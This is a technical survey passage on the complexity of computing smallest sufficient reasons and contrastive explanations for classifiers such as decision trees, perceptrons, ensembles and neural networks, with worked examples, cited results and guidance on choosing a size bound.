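The restriction to free diagrams is essential. Take a formula made of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions to hold. A diagram can check each clause with three inner nodes, moving to the next clause if one of the conditions holds and to a 0-leaf if none does. If the last clause holds, it moves to a 1-leaf. This diagram assigns class 1 to some input exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so recognizing constant diagrams is coNP-hard in general. The deletion test fails because a path to the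 1-leaf may require a feature to be 0 in one clause and 1 in another. One can find and remove such contradictions in a tree because only one path leads to each node, but in a diagram many paths with different values may lead to the same node.

For a perceptron, we can test in linear time whether A is a sufficient reason by setting each free feature to its worst value. Suppose the perceptron assigns class 1 when the weighted sum reaches a threshold, and e has class 1. Among the inputs that agree with e on A, the sum is lowest when every free feature with a positive weight is 0 and every free feature with a negative weight is 1. If this lowest sum reaches the threshold, all the others do too, and A is a sufficient reason. If e has class 0, we check the highest sum instead. The test works because sufficiency depends only on the worst case. Counting the matching inputs that keep the decision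 is #P-complete for perceptrons, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

The same idea works for every monotone classifier, since switching a feature from 0 to 1 never turns class 1 into class 0. If e has class 0, the test sets all free features to 1 and evaluates the classifier once. If the result is still class 0, every input that agrees with e on A has class 0. If e has class 1, the test sets the free features to 0 instead. For the payment with six zeros, the test of {N, M} sets F, T, L and R to 1, and the payment remains unflagged. The test of {N} also sets M to 1, which triggers the address rule.

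This test uses only the classifier's output, so it applies to a monotone neural network or a monotone forest as well as to a short rule. The user has to know that the classifier is monotone, for example because its designers built it that way. The size-bounded search is then in XP, but finding a smallest reason can still be NP-hard when the size bound k is unrestricted.

### Finding a smallest reason by ranking

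For perceptrons, the search is unnecessary. Consider one that flags a payment if

5N − 4K + 3M + 2F ≥ 5,

where K means that the merchant is known and the other letters have the same meaning as before. A payment from a new account has a mismatched address, an unknown merchant and a domestic card. Its score is 5 + 3 = 8, so the perceptron flags it. The following table shows how much the score can fall if each feature is free.

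| Feature | Weight | Value | Worst value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account (N) | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Known merchant (K) | −4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Address mismatch (M) | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Foreign card (F) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lowest possible score is 8 minus the losses of all the free features. If nothing is fixed, it is 8 − 12 = −4. Fixing N, which has the largest loss, raises it to 1, and fixing K as well raises it to 5, which is just enough to flag the payment. So {N, K} is a smallest sufficient reason. It includes K even though the payment has K=0, because the unknown merchant contributes more to the decision than the mismatched address does.

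The ranking is correct because, among all sets of s features, the set with the s largest losses leaves the smallest total loss among the free features, and so has the highest worst-case score. If this set fails, every other set of s features fails too, so the search needs to test only one set of each size, or at most n+1 sets in all. For the image with 784 pixels and k = 10, it needs at most 11 tests instead of more than 10^22. In their proof for perceptrons, Barceló and colleagues sort the features by a closely related score, which is the weight if the feature is 1 and minus the weight if it is 0.

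*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) extends the method to generalized additive models, which replace each weighted feature with a function of that feature and add up the results. The function may be a curve, a neural network or a group of boosted trees. Ranking works as before once one knows the lowest and highest value of each function. If every feature has a constant number of possible values, one can find these extremes by trying every value. If the functions are splines, which are smooth curves made of low-degree polynomial pieces, one can calculate the extremes directly, even for continuous features. In both cases, finding a smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time.

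The extremes are hard to find when the functions are neural networks or boosted trees and the features have large or continuous ranges. The sufficiency test is then coNP-complete, and finding a smallest reason is coNP-hard. But each function depends on only one feature, so a solver can look for the extremes of each function separately. Bassan and colleagues therefore place the smallest-reason problem for these models in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a solver for NP problems, so the number of calls to the solver is polynomial whatever k is. They also suggest dividing each feature's range into a few intervals before training, which returns the model to the easy case. They leave open what happens when the functions may depend on several features.

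Which classifiers are harder depends on whether the reason must hold for one input or for all of them. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, consider feature sets that are sufficient reasons for the decisions on all inputs at once. For a perceptron with weights 6, 4, 2 and 1 and threshold 6, the first three features form such a set, because the last one could matter only if the others added up to 5, and they always add up to an even number. With arbitrary weights, deciding whether some of them add up to a given number is NP-complete, and finding a smallest set that is sufficient for all inputs of a linear model is coNP-complete. For decision trees, finding such a set takes polynomial time, while finding a smallest sufficient reason for one decision is NP-hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* reports a similar result for trees when explanations may fail with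 some probability. Finding a subset-minimal set is then NP-hard for one decision but takes polynomial time for the whole tree.

### Decision sets and lists

A decision set looks easier to read than a tree, but for some decision sets the search fails at k = 0. The proof starts from a problem about formulas in disjunctive normal form (DNF). Such a formula consists of terms joined by "or", and it is a tautology if at least one term applies under every assignment of values to the variables. Deciding whether a DNF formula with at most three conditions per term is a tautology is coNP-complete. Ordyniak and colleagues turn this into a question about sufficient reasons:

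1. Set all variables to 0. If no term applies, the formula is not a tautology, and there is nothing left to do.
2. Otherwise, build a decision set with the same terms and default class 0, using the variables as features. The input with only zeros gets class 1.
3. Ask whether this decision has a sufficient reason with at most 0 features.

At size zero, the answer is yes exactly when every input gets class 1, which means the formula is a tautology. An XP algorithm would therefore decide a coNP-complete problem in polynomial time, so none exists for decision sets unless P = NP. The same is true of decision lists, because any decision set is equivalent to a list with its terms first and its default class last.

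A decision set can have an exception that is very hard to find. The terms (x=0), (x=1 and y=0), (y=1 and z=0) and (z=1) together cover all eight inputs, but without the last term they miss x=y=z=1. A chain of the same form with 50 features, also without its last term, misses only one input out of about 10^15, which random sampling would almost certainly not find.

Such a chain is still easy to check because its terms have at most two conditions. An input that no term covers must violate every term, and violating a two-condition term means making at least one of two statements true. Finding an input that meets all these requirements, or showing that none exists, takes polynomial time. For a decision list, one can check each rule of the other class for an input that meets its conditions and violates all earlier rules. The search is therefore in XP for decision sets and lists with at most two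 conditions per rule, and the hardness begins at three.

The difficulty of testing a set also depends on the decision to be explained. If a decision set gives an input its default class, A is a sufficient reason exactly when every term contains a condition that contradicts a value fixed by A. For the payment with six zeros, all four terms require N=1 or M=1, so {N, M} is a sufficient reason. This check is fast however long the terms are. The reduction above concerns the other decisions, in which some term applies. Testing a set for one of these means determining whether the terms together cover every input that matches the fixed values.

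The problem remains even if we search only for reasons with at least one feature. For k = 2, we take three copies of the formula, each with its own variables, and join them with "and". If the original has m terms, multiplying out gives a DNF formula with m³ terms. If the original is a tautology, so is the new formula, and the empty set is a sufficient reason. If it is not, any choice of two features fixes no variables in at least one copy, and that copy can be made false, which makes the whole formula false. A sufficient reason with at most two features therefore exists exactly when the original formula is a tautology. The same argument works for every fixed k, using k+1 copies.

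### Ensembles and neural networks

A majority ensemble can represent any DNF formula. For each of the formula's m terms, take a small tree that votes for class 1 if the term applies, then add m−1 trees that always vote for class 1. A majority of the 2m−1 trees is m votes, so the ensemble assigns class 1 exactly when at least one term applies. The three trees for the payment rule follow this construction, with two groups of conditions in place of terms. Recognizing constant ensembles is still coNP-hard if the terms have at most three conditions, in which case each tree needs at most three inner nodes.

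Ordyniak and colleagues get by with even smaller trees in a proof based on Clique, where the question is whether a network of n points contains q that are all linked. Each point becomes a feature, so an input selects some of the points. The ensemble contains three kinds of trees:

- for every unlinked pair, n identical trees that vote for class 0 if the input selects both points, and for class 1 otherwise
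- for every point, one tree that votes for class 1 if the input selects it
- enough trees that always vote for class 0 to make a majority require all the votes of the first kind and q of the second

Take four points a, b, c and d with links ab, ac, bc and cd, and let q = 3. The unlinked pairs are ad and bd, so there are eight trees of the first kind and four of the second. Nine trees that always vote for class 0 bring the total to 21, so a majority is 11. Selecting a, b and c gives 8 + 3 = 11 votes for class 1. Selecting a, c and d gives only 4 + 3 = 7, because the four trees for the pair ad change their votes. Of the 16 possible inputs, the ensemble assigns class 1 only to the one that selects a, b and c. In general, the ensemble is constant exactly when the network does not contain q points that are all linked to each other. No tree has more than two inner nodes, and all the trees can test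 the features in the same order, so restricting tree size and feature order does not make the search feasible.

Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, extend these results to other ensembles. They prove that the sufficiency test is coNP-complete, and the smallest-reason problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete, for ensembles of decision trees and for ensembles of linear models. They also identify and close a gap in earlier proofs about smallest reasons. Limiting the number of trees makes the problems easier, but two linear models are enough to make them hard. For example, one perceptron might vote for class 1 if a weighted sum is at least t, and another if the same sum is at most t. A majority requires both votes, so the pair assigns class 1 only to inputs whose sum is exactly t. If t is positive, the all-zeros input gets class 0, so the pair is constant exactly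 when no subset of the weights adds up to t. A single perceptron has an obvious worst input, but with two, changing a feature can move one toward class 1 and the other away from it.

A neural network can represent any logical formula with only a polynomial increase in size. Barceló and colleagues consider networks of ReLU units, which compute a weighted sum plus a constant and replace negative results with 0. For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not x". The unit max(0, x₁ + … + xₘ − (m − 1)) computes the "and" of m inputs, because its result is 1 if all of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. "Or" can be built from these two. The network is constant exactly when the formula it represents is always true or always false. The sufficiency test is coNP-complete, even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

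All these results concern the worst case. They rule out an algorithm that runs in polynomial time on every forest or network, even if users only want reasons with one or two features. The test may still be fast for some forests and networks, and solvers often handle large instances of coNP-complete problems.

### Why contrastive explanations are easier

The search for a smallest contrastive explanation needs to evaluate the classifier only once per feature set, so it stays in XP even for the ensembles and networks above.

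The difference comes from how many inputs a small set of features leaves open. With 100 binary features, changing at most five given features can produce only 32 inputs, while fixing five and freeing the rest leaves 2^95, or about 4 × 10^28. A contrastive explanation needs only one input with a different class as its certificate, which takes a single evaluation to check, whereas a sufficient reason is correct only if all the inputs it leaves open get the same class.

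A set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when the set of all remaining features is not a contrastive explanation, as Bassan and colleagues note in their 2024 paper. But when the first set is small, the second is large. With 100 features, for example, asking whether five are sufficient means asking whether changing the other 95 could change the decision. A small bound on the size of sufficient reasons therefore does not help answer the corresponding contrastive question.

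Without a size bound, searching for a contrastive explanation, like searching for a sufficient reason, requires deciding whether the classifier is constant. A decision has a contrastive explanation exactly when the classifier is not constant, so deciding whether one exists is NP-hard for decision sets, ensembles and networks. Bounding the size avoids this question, because the search then only has to determine whether changing at most k features can alter the decision. In the example with four points, a search from the all-zeros input finds the explanation {a, b, c} after at most 15 evaluations. A bound does not avoid the question for sufficient reasons, because the empty set is a sufficient reason exactly when the classifier is constant.

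### Searching with a solver

For neural networks, the smallest-reason problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when k is part of the input. Barceló and colleagues prove this by a reduction from Shortest Implicant Core, which asks whether at most k conditions from a given term of a DNF formula are enough to make the whole formula true. The reduction takes an input that satisfies the term and asks for a sufficient reason with at most k features. To stop the reason from relying on variables outside the term, they replace each outside variable with k+1 copies and join k+1 versions of the formula with "and", each with its own copies. A reason with at most k features includes no outside variables from at least one version, so its features from the term must be enough to make that version true.

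In this proof, k grows with the formula. If k is fixed, there are only about n^k sets to choose from, and the problem drops from Σ₂ᵖ to coNP. The certificate for a "no" answer is then a polynomial-length list that gives, for each set, one input that agrees with e on that set but gets another class. With 100 features and k = 2, the list has at most 5,051 inputs.

The size-bounded search can therefore still work if a solver performs the tests. For each feature set, a SAT solver (a program that looks for assignments satisfying a logical formula) or a neural network verifier looks for an input with the same values on the set but a different class. If it proves that no such input exists, the set is a sufficient reason. The search makes about n^k calls to the solver. The following times for 100 features assume that each call takes a tenth of a second.

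| Bound (k) | Calls | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 8 minutes |
| 3 | 166,751 | 4.6 hours |
| 5 | 79 million | 92 days |

Verifiers for neural networks can be much slower. In the heart-disease experiment of Refaeli and colleagues, each call took at least about half a minute. At that speed, even a search with k = 2 would take 42 hours.

de Haan and Szeider (2013), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Reasoning Problems Beyond NP*, developed a general theory for problems with this structure. Their class ∃ᵏ∀* contains problems in which one first makes a choice of size k and then checks a condition for all assignments to any number of other variables. The smallest-reason problem has this form, with the features as the choice and the completions as the assignments. Instead of making n^k separate calls, one can also combine all the tests into one formula of about n^k times the size, which is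 unsatisfiable exactly when some set passes. Problems that allow such a translation, in time n^f(k), form the class Xco-NP.

De Haan and Szeider do not count membership in Xco-NP as a form of tractability, because a translation that takes n^k steps is already impractical when k is larger than about 3. They reserve the term for problems that can be translated in time f(k) · n^c, which keeps the formula at a manageable size for the solver. SAT solvers at the time could already routinely handle hundreds of thousands of variables and clauses, so such a translation can be useful even though the problem remains NP-hard or coNP-hard.

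The table below summarizes the results for exact sufficient reasons, with k as the only parameter. The "not in XP" entries hold if P ≠ NP.

| Model | Sufficiency test | Search for a smallest reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, free binary decision diagram | Linear time | In XP |
| Monotone classifier | One evaluation | In XP |
| Decision set or list, at most two conditions per rule | Polynomial time | In XP |
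| Perceptron | Linear time | Unnecessary; ranking takes polynomial time |
| Additive model with splines or few values per feature | Polynomial time | Unnecessary; ranking takes polynomial time |
| Additive model with networks or boosted trees, large or continuous ranges | coNP-complete | Not in XP; ranking possible with a solver |
| Decision set or list, three or more conditions per rule | coNP-complete | Not in XP; about n^k solver calls |
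| Majority ensemble of small trees | coNP-complete | Not in XP; about n^k solver calls |
| Ensemble of two or more linear models | coNP-complete | Not in XP; about n^k solver calls |
| ReLU network | coNP-complete | Not in XP; about n^k solver calls |

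## Choosing the bound: what readers can use and how large smallest reasons are

A size-bounded search is practical only for small k, so it helps only if readers need small reasons and classifiers' decisions have them. The usual argument is that people can take in only a few features at once, so large reasons are of little use, and that for small k the roughly n^k tests may be feasible. A search that finds no reason is also useful, because it proves that the decision has no sufficient reason short enough to read.

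Koriche and Bounia (2026) claim that readers can handle at most four or five interacting variables, and that sufficient reasons are often too large to be practical. If both claims are right, a search with a bound suited to readers will often find that no sufficient reason fits within it.

### What people can keep in mind

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) is the oldest psychological source that explanation researchers cite for the idea that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Each item is a chunk, which may itself have parts. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as three agency names, CIA, FBI and NSA. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) describes the seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. It reviews a wide range of experiments and concludes that people can hold about four chunks when they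 can neither rehearse the items nor group them. *The Magical Mystery Four* gives a range of three to five meaningful items for young adults.

The figure of four or five interacting variables matches the results of a different kind of experiment. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), 30 academic staff and graduate students interpreted graphs of statistical interactions, in which the effect of each variable depends on the values of the others. Participants were slower and less accurate on four-way interactions than on three-way ones, and they did no better than chance on a five-way interaction.

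These limits apply only loosely to a sufficient reason. The experimenters chose interactions because people cannot split them into smaller tasks, but a reader can check a sufficient reason one feature at a time. To see whether a ten-feature reason also covers a second applicant, the reader does not have to keep all ten features in mind. The limits matter more when the reader asks how the features work together, for example what would happen if two of them changed. Koriche and Bounia point out that k features with c values each have c^k combinations, so five binary features have 32. Their global explanations involve all of these combinations, while a sufficient reason for one decision involves only one.

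### Experiments with longer and shorter explanations

Two user studies varied the length of explanations. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reports six online experiments with 600 participants in total. Participants saw a decision set describing an alien's food preferences or medical treatment, some observations about the alien, and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation was consistent with the rules. The two experiments on length used decision sets of two, six or ten lines, and 161 of their 200 participants passed the practice questions. Each extra line added 3.8 seconds to the response time in the food experiment and 3.3 seconds in the medical one, so participants took about half a minute longer with ten lines than with two. Length had little effect on accuracy.

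Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, repeated the design with 900 recruits and added two tasks: predicting the recommendation, and judging whether a change to one observation would change the answer. Explanations had two, five or ten lines. Each extra line added about one second to response time, and length again had no significant effect on accuracy. Each newly defined concept added about six seconds. The type of question affected response time more than length did. Questions about a change took 14 to 21 seconds longer than predictions, while eight extra lines added eight or nine seconds.

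These results suggest that short explanations save readers time, but they don't support any particular bound. Both studies tested only three lengths and fitted a straight line, so neither could find a point at which explanations stop being usable. Both research teams also told participants to put accuracy first and excluded those who failed the practice questions, so difficulty may have appeared as longer response times instead of errors. Most importantly, they varied the number of rules in a whole decision set, not the number of features in a reason for one decision. Readers of a ten-line decision set must search for the line that applies, whereas a ten-feature reason is a single line. A bound of five to seven features is therefore a reasonable convention, but no experiment described here has tested it.

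### Sizes measured on decision trees

The largest set of measurements is from *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021). They trained ten trees on each of 90 datasets, with no limit on depth, and used a constraint solver to find a smallest sufficient reason for up to 100 randomly chosen inputs per tree. They published figures for 12 datasets, chosen from those with many inputs or many features. The table shows six of these. Each binary feature is a test that occurs in the tree, so one numerical quantity can produce many features.

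| Dataset | Binary features (average) | Median size of a smallest reason | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal reoffending (compas) | 46 | 6 | 14 |
| Contraceptive choice | 89 | 11 | 20 |
| Spam e-mail (spambase) | 265 | 15 | 29 |
| Census income (adult) | 2,975 | 16 | 36 |
| Farm advertisements | 265 | 20 | 99 |
| Handwritten 4 or 9 (MNIST) | 268 | 22 | 30 |

The medians roughly indicate how many inputs have a readable reason. For compas, at least half of the inputs have a reason with six features or fewer. For each of the other 11 datasets, the median is 11 or more, so at most half of the inputs have a reason with ten features or fewer, and the share with seven or fewer is no higher.

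Izza, Huang and colleagues found much smaller reasons in *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022). They limited their trees to a depth of 16 and explained up to 500 inputs for each of seven datasets. The average size of the smallest reasons ranged from 4.4 to 8.2 features across the datasets and was below seven on five of them. The longest had between 11 and 14 features.

Two of the datasets appear in both studies. For adult, the average in the second study is 6.8 features, compared with a median of 16 in the first, and for spambase it is 7.4 compared with 15. Two likely causes are the size of the trees and the unit of counting. The adult trees had about 12,900 nodes in the first study and 1,241 in the second, and Izza and colleagues counted income or age as one feature however many thresholds the tree applied to it. A size bound is therefore hard to interpret without knowing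 what counts as a feature. The definition also affects the search, since one can test every subset of about a dozen original features, as for adult, in a few milliseconds, while 2,975 binary features have more than 10^42 subsets of size 16.

The size of the reasons also depends on the type of model. On a dataset of chess endgames, the smallest reasons for Izza and colleagues' trees averaged 4.8 features. The sufficient reasons they computed for a naive Bayes classifier trained on the same dataset averaged 12.2 features.

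In both studies, smallest reasons were hardly shorter than those from quick methods that remove features one at a time. Audemard and colleagues found the same median size for both on 11 of their 12 datasets, and the medians differed by one feature on the other. In the trees they trained, subset-minimal reasons were rarely far larger than smallest ones, although they can be, as the payment example showed. For such trees, an exhaustive search is mainly useful for proving that no shorter reason exists.

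Contrastive explanations were much smaller. The median size of the subset-minimal ones was between two and four features on all 12 datasets, and the largest had 16. A bound of five is therefore much less restrictive for questions about what would change a decision than for questions about what guarantees it.

### Random forests and neural networks

For random forests, the sizes of smallest reasons are largely unknown. The same group tried to compute them for 250 inputs from each of 15 datasets, with a limit of 600 seconds per input (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021, *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*). They succeeded for ten of the 3,750 inputs, all from the compas dataset. They failed even for a forest of 25 trees that uses 13 features to predict whether a student will find a job. These failures do not show that the reasons are large, because the method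 looked for a smallest reason of any size. A search with k = 2 or 3 that uses a solver for each test might have found short ones.

In Refaeli and colleagues' experiment with neural additive models, the heart-disease reasons had only about two features on average, but this probably understates their size across all inputs. The search reaches small sets first, so it is most likely to finish in time on inputs with small reasons. The 47 inputs on which it did not finish probably have larger ones.

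Images are a harder case. Suppose a network recognizes a handwritten 2 in an image of 784 pixels, and we fix five of those pixels. Someone could almost always draw a clear 7 using the other 779. If the network recognizes that 7, the five pixels are not a sufficient reason. An accurate digit classifier will therefore rarely have sufficient reasons with only five pixels.

Researchers who explain image classifiers usually avoid this problem by weakening the definition. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), for example, a set of features is sufficient if holding them fixed keeps the decision the same for all inputs within a given radius of the original. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which presents the tool VeriX+, sets this radius at 5% for handwritten digits and 1% for traffic signs and small photographs. Changes that small are not enough to draw a 7. If the network's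 decision never changes within the radius, even the empty set is sufficient.

Reasons of this kind can still be hard to read. *VeriX* (2022), which introduced the original tool, reports that a fully connected network's reasons for digits are scattered over the background, where the network relies on the absence of white pixels to rule out other digits. For a convolutional network trained on traffic signs, the reasons could leave out the pixels around the sign. Scattered background pixels do not count as one chunk for a reader, though a compact group might.

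The pixel counts from these tools are also neither upper nor lower limits on the size of the smallest reason that is sufficient for all inputs. Any set that is sufficient for all inputs is also sufficient within the radius, so the smallest reason within the radius is no larger than the smallest one for all inputs. But the tools look for subset-minimal reasons, which can be larger than the smallest one within the radius.

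Recent work has made such reasons easier to compute but has not closed this gap. VeriX+ cut the average time for one convolutional digit network from 439 to 46 seconds, but did not make the reasons significantly smaller. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate bounds to discard many irrelevant features, and reports smaller reasons and shorter running times than VeriX+ on medium and large networks. It also estimates how far its reasons are from subset-minimal ones. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that VeriX did well on medical data but failed on most image tasks once the networks had 200 neurons per hidden layer.

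### What a "no" is worth

A "no" at k = 5 means that a five-feature explanation from a heuristic tool cannot guarantee the decision, which is a useful warning to anyone who has received one. The answer at k = 5 is less useful for comparing decisions if most of them get the same answer, as they would for most of the trees in the table.

Counting necessary features can often rule out a bound k without a search. Audemard and colleagues call a feature necessary if every sufficient reason contains it. With binary features, a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the decision, so n evaluations of the classifier find all the necessary features. If there are more than k of them, no sufficient reason has k features or fewer. In seven of the 12 datasets, the median number of necessary features was eight or more, so this check rules out a bound of seven almost immediately for at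 least half of the inputs in each.

When there are fewer than k necessary features, they shorten the search because every set it tries must include them. For decision trees, Audemard and colleagues also show how to find the relevant features in polynomial time. These are the features that occur in at least one subset-minimal reason, and the search can ignore all others. At the median values for compas, an input has three necessary features, 16 relevant features, and a smallest reason of six features. Knowing the necessary and relevant features reduces the search from as many as 10.9 million sets to at most 378, because it only has to choose up to three of the 13 remaining relevant features.

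The number of features that are relevant but not necessary can affect search time more than the size of the reason does. For the farm advertisements, the median input has 16 necessary features, 73 relevant features and a smallest reason of 20 features. Finding that reason means choosing at most four of the 57 relevant features that aren't necessary. This gives about 426,000 sets, which take less than half a second to check at a million tests a second. For the digits 4 and 9, the corresponding medians are nine, 91 and 22. Choosing 13 of 82 features would take more than ten years at the same rate.

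### Excluding impossible inputs

Some reasons are long only because they rule out inputs that cannot occur. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with two binary features, f1 and f2. We can read f1 as "income above 50,000" and f2 as "income above 30,000". The classifier grants a loan if f1 or f2 is 1. An applicant who earns 20,000 has f1=0 and f2=0, so the classifier denies the loan.

If the two features can vary independently, the only sufficient reason for this decision is {f1, f2}. Fixing f2=0 alone is not enough, because the classifier would grant the loan to an applicant with f1=1 and f2=0. But this combination is impossible, because an income above 50,000 is also above 30,000. Once we exclude it, {f2} is a sufficient reason, and the explanation becomes "your income is not above 30,000".

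Excluding impossible inputs never makes a smallest reason longer. A set of features that keeps the decision the same for all inputs also does so for the possible ones, so every old reason still works, and it may now contain a smaller one. The reasons measured by Audemard and colleagues probably include many features that constraints would remove, because their trees split numerical quantities into separate threshold tests and their definition covers all combinations of 0 and 1, including impossible ones.

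However, constraints can also create reasons that do not reflect how the classifier works. Suppose the bank looks only at f1 and refuses everyone who earns 50,000 or less. For the applicant with 20,000, {f1} is a sufficient reason, but so is {f2}, because anyone who earns 30,000 or less also earns 50,000 or less. Both reasons have one feature, so minimizing size does not single out the one the bank uses. Cooper and Amgoud choose between them by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match the reason. Every applicant covered by f2=0 is also covered by f1=0, but not the other way round, so they keep only {f1}.

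The sufficiency test must now ignore impossible inputs, and its difficulty depends on the form of the constraints. For a decision tree, the test checks whether any possible input matches the fixed values and reaches a leaf of the other class. Constraints on thresholds have the form "if f1=1, then f2=1". Each involves only two conditions, so the test still takes polynomial time and the search remains in XP. With arbitrary constraints, deciding whether any possible input reaches a given leaf can be as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, so the test becomes coNP-hard even for a tree with one inner node.

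Comparing coverage is harder still. Cooper and Amgoud show that, for general classifiers, deciding whether another reason covers strictly more possible inputs than a given one is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. On a sample of m inputs with n features, the comparison takes time proportional to m²·n for any classifier and constraints, but the results hold only for the sample.

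### Short reasons and useful reasons

A longer reason can be more helpful than the shortest one. When all n features are binary and independent, a reason with k features applies to 2^(n−k) inputs, so a shortest reason is also one of the most general. But this measure counts rare inputs the same as common ones. For the payment with six zeros, {N, M} covers four times as many possible payments as {F, T, L, M}. Suppose that 90% of real payments are small, domestic and made by day, with a matching address, while only 40% come from old accounts. Then {F, T, L, M} covers 90% of real payments and {N, M} covers at most 40%.

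Some user studies also suggest that more detail can help. Lage and colleagues cite one in which complete explanations helped people understand a recommender system accurately, and others in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. They also cite a study of clinical decision support in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made users rely on the system too much, while short ones had the opposite effects.

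The size-bounded search can accommodate these concerns by treating size as a limit rather than the goal. It can collect all sufficient reasons with at most k features, instead of stopping at the first, and then choose among them by another criterion, such as coverage of real cases or whether the reader can verify the features. In the worst case, this takes no longer than a search that finds no such reason.

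A second difficulty is that an input can have several smallest reasons, and a tool that shows only one hides the others. Audemard and colleagues construct trees in which the number of smallest reasons for one input grows exponentially with the square root of the number of features. A tree with 101 features and 203 nodes can give one input 1,024 smallest reasons. In practice the number was usually small, with a median between two and eight on nine of the 12 datasets. For the digits 3 and 8 the median was 32, and some inputs from two datasets had more than 10,000.

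There are still far fewer ties than subset-minimal reasons. For the digits 3 and 8, the median input had almost 15 million subset-minimal reasons. When there are too many to show, Audemard and colleagues suggest reporting the necessary and relevant features, or the share of subset-minimal reasons that contain each feature. For one digit with about 19 million reasons, six features were necessary and 94 were relevant. This summary shows which features matter, but the necessary features alone are usually not a sufficient reason. The payment with six zeros has no necessary features, because no single change would get it flagged.

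### Setting k

The choice of k depends on a limit from the reader and a limit from the computer. For the reader, five to seven features is a sensible default, and a higher limit is reasonable if people will use the reason as a checklist. The limit from the computer follows from the number of tests that fit into the available time. If one test takes t seconds and T seconds are available, k can be at most the largest number for which

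C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k) ≤ T/t.

The following table gives this number for one hour on one processor.

| Features (n) | 1 microsecond per test | 1 millisecond | 0.1 second | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 1 |
| 50 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 784 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first column is realistic for a small decision tree, and the last for a neural network with a slow verifier. Before using the table, it pays to do three things:

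- Change each feature on its own to find the necessary ones. If there are q of them, replace n by n − q and read the result as the number of features that the search can add to those q. For a decision tree, also leave out the irrelevant features.
- Find a subset-minimal reason first, so that the search only has to look for smaller ones.
- Keep a sample of inputs with their classes, and reject a feature set as soon as an input of another class matches it. This avoids many slow tests.

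The bound is the smaller of the reader's limit and the computer's limit. With 50 features and a fast test, the computer could check sets of up to nine features, so the reader's limit of seven sets the bound. A "no" then means that the decision has no sufficient reason of readable length, and the remaining options are a contrastive explanation or a reason that holds only with high probability. With 100 features and a test that takes a tenth of a second, the computer can check only sets of up to two features. A "no" in this case does not rule out a reason with three to seven features, and searching for one requires a faster method than trying every set.

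## Why the size bound stays in the exponent

For a decision tree with n features and a size bound of k, the search tests about n^k feature sets. A fixed-parameter algorithm would remove k from the exponent of n, but one probably does not exist, because finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree is the same problem as finding a smallest hitting set.

### From a tree to a family of sets

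For an input e to a decision tree, each leaf of the other class has a set of features whose required values on the path to that leaf differ from their values in e. Fixing any one of these features at its value in e makes the leaf unreachable. If all of them are free, some input that agrees with e on the fixed features reaches the leaf and gets the other class. A set A of features is therefore a sufficient reason exactly when it contains at least one feature from each leaf's set, which makes A a hitting set for these sets.

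The payments tree has five leaves labelled "flag". For the payment with six zeros, they give the following sets.

| Path to the leaf | Features that differ from the payment |
|---|---|
| N=1, F=1 | {N, F} |
| N=1, F=0, T=1 | {N, T} |
| N=1, F=0, T=0, L=1 | {N, L} |
| N=0, M=1, R=1 | {M, R} |
| N=1, F=0, T=0, L=0, M=1, R=1 | {N, M, R} |

The last set is redundant because any set that shares a feature with {M, R} also shares one with {N, M, R}. The other four sets form the family used as the hitting set example at the start. Its smallest hitting sets are {N, M} and {N, R}.

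The family also gives the necessary and relevant features directly. A feature is necessary if it forms a set on its own, because every hitting set must then include it. A feature is relevant if it occurs in at least one of the sets left after removing every set that contains another. In the payment family, all six features are relevant.

### From a family of sets to a tree

The first translation lets us solve the tree problem with an algorithm for hitting set. To prove that the tree problem is hard, we need to go in the other direction and turn any family of sets into a tree. Ordyniak and colleagues do this as follows.

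1. Create one binary feature for each element.
2. For each set in the family, take the input that has 1 for the elements of the set and 0 for all others.
3. Build a tree that assigns class 1 to these inputs and class 0 to every other input.
4. Ask for a sufficient reason with at most k features for the input with only zeros.

The tree in step 3 starts as a single leaf of class 0 and grows one input at a time. Each new input reaches a leaf of class 0. A chain of tests on the remaining features replaces this leaf and leads to class 1 only if all the values match the input's. A family of m sets over n elements needs at most mn tests, so the finished tree has at most 2mn + 1 nodes.

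The tree has one leaf of class 1 for each set. The path to this leaf tests every feature and requires a 1 for exactly the elements of the set. These elements are therefore the features where the path differs from the all-zeros input, so the family read off the tree consists of the original sets.

For the four payment sets, with the features in the order N, F, T, L, M, R, the construction gives a tree with 18 inner nodes and 19 leaves. This tree flags four of the 64 possible payments, while the original rule flags 37. The two classifiers still have the same 27 sufficient reasons for the payment with six zeros, because the families they give have the same hitting sets.

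The construction takes polynomial time and leaves k unchanged. Since hitting set is NP-hard, and W[2]-hard with k as the parameter, so is finding a smallest sufficient reason for a decision tree. The translation from trees to sets also leaves k unchanged, so the tree problem is W[2]-complete. These results hold even if every path must test the features in the same order, because the trees in the construction already do.

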